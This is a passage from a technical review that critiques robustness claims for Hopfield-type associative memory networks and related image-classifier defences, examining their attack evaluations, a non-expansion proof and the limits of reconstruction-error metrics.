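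A direct gradient attack on the CRHN would fail because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so the gradient that reaches the image through it is zero. An attacker can get around this with the method of Athalye and colleagues, which replaces the sign function with a smooth function only when calculating the gradient. The attacker could also change the image until the encoder's output, before the sign function is applied, resembles that of another stored image. The encoder is an ordinary convolutional network, so its gradients should be usable. Training the RHN without gradients does not prevent these attacks, because they need gradients with respect to the pixels, not the weights.

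The transferred images had some adversarial effect. With 100 stored images, the CRHN's error was 0.0064 under PGD and 0.0002 under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.7, even though the noise was larger. The autoencoder and the CRHN both use convolutional encoders, which if anything should help the attack transfer. But there is no particular reason to expect an attack designed to spoil an autoencoder's output to push the CRHN toward a different memory.

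The modern Hopfield baseline looks surprisingly weak. With 250 stored images, it already failed under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.1. If two stored images typically differ by 0.5 per pixel, they are 48 units apart, even counting only one value for each of the 9,216 pixels. Noise of that strength would have to deviate by about 22 standard deviations to bring the altered image closer to the wrong one. A Hopfield layer that stored the images themselves, scaled to equal length, and used a large β would almost never make that mistake. The baseline's errors therefore probably result from how Lin and colleagues configured or trained it, and are weak evidence about the exponential energy.

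### The proof that changes don't grow

Lin and colleagues also offer a proof that the RHN doesn't amplify an attacker's change. They model one recall step as F(x) = φ(WWᵀx), where W has orthonormal columns and φ is an activation function that never increases the distance between two inputs. Multiplying by WWᵀ projects the input onto a subspace, which can't increase distances either. So after any number of steps, the change in the output is no larger than the change in the input.

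But a network with this property everywhere can't store two separate memories with basins around them. Suppose a and b are resting states of F at distance d, and m is the midpoint between them. F(m) must be within d/2 of both a and b, and m is the only such point, so m is also a resting state. The same argument applies to every other point between a and b, so the network would leave any blend of the two memories unchanged.

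The real CRHN corrects errors, so the bound can't describe all of it. Most obviously, the bound leaves out the sign function. If an attacker moves one entry of the code from 0.01 to −0.01, the sign function's output moves from +1 to −1, a change a hundred times as large.

Their argument about noise has a similar limit. Projecting random noise from 10,000 dimensions onto 100 removes 99% of its energy on average. But an attacker can choose a change that lies entirely within those 100 dimensions, and the projection then removes none of it.

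The Hopfield part may not explain the adversarial results. When Lin and colleagues removed the RHN and kept the encoder, sign function and decoder, the error under Gaussian noise rose from 0.113 to 0.306 with 500 stored images. With 50 or 100 images, the numbers used in the table of attacks, the error was at most 0.0004 with or without the RHN. They did not repeat this comparison under attack.

### Recall error and correct labels

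A low reconstruction error means that the recalled image is close to the original on average across its pixels, but a classifier could still mislabel it. The CRHN experiments included no classifier to test this.

The images the CRHN recalls under PGD could in principle still contain an effective adversarial change. A change of 8/255 per pixel with the right pattern is enough to fool most ordinary classifiers, and its mean squared size is only 0.0039 on the scale from −1 to +1. The CRHN's error under PGD is larger, at 0.0064.

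Large errors can also be harmless. Brightening a whole photograph by 0.35 gives an error of about 0.12, similar to the modern Hopfield network's, but most people and many classifiers would still recognise the subject.

Average error also doesn't show whether a memory has recalled the wrong image perfectly, which is the failure that matters most. If two unrelated photographs have a mean squared difference of 0.5, one such mistake among 50 images adds 0.01 to the average error. The CRHN's error of 0.021 could therefore mean slight blur in every image or complete failure on two of the 50. The standard deviation of its error between runs was about as large as the mean, which would fit occasional complete failures. Counting how often the recalled image was closest to the correct memory would distinguish blur from wrong recall.

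The task is also easier than classification in one respect, because every test image was an altered copy of a stored image and the correct answer was therefore already in memory. A classifier has to label images it has never seen, which may lie much closer to a boundary than the stored ones.

### Tests on larger classifiers

The Ottawa group has also applied the alignment penalty to ordinary classifiers. In *DeepDefense*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 so that the gradient at each of the first three layers points along that layer's activity. They report up to 15.2% higher accuracy than adversarial training under APGD, a self-tuning form of PGD that AutoAttack also uses. They also tested the networks with the gradient-free Square Attack, which makes the evaluation clearly better than that of the memory experiments.

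Their theoretical argument covers only very small changes. If the gradient points exactly along the input, a small change at right angles to the input doesn't affect the loss, but a larger one still might. The alignment was also much weaker on new images. In the first layer, the cosine between gradient and activity fell from about 0.94 in training to 0.54 in testing, where the part of the gradient at right angles to the activity was 84% as long as the whole gradient.

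Lin and colleagues also report that DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change to the input that causes a misclassification, needed changes 20 to 30 times as large against their network. DeepFool uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, so a flattened gradient can make it overshoot. Lin and colleagues' method has no Hopfield dynamics, so any gain from it is evidence only about the penalty.

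Shin, Yun and Bae, in *Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure* (2026), consider an attacker who has obtained a copy of an image classifier's weights. To defend the classifier, its owner inserts a Hopfield-type module after the first activation layer and trains only that module, using 5% of the original training data. The module changes the features continuously, following Hopfield-type equations, and a normalisation step limits how much it can amplify a change in its input.

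On CIFAR-10, the repaired classifier had 90.4% accuracy on clean images and 84.8% on adversarial ones, 6.2 points more than after adversarial fine-tuning. The main test is again one of transfer, since the attacker builds the images on the leaked version, not the repaired one. That threat is realistic, and the result is useful for an owner who needs a quick repair. Shin and colleagues say that the method also works against white-box attacks with enough computing power, but the 84.8% is for attacks built on the leaked model.

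Neither the module nor the Ottawa memories use a high interaction order. These studies extend Hopfield-type models to colour photographs, but they don't measure how the smallest change that fools a DAM varies as the interaction order n increases.
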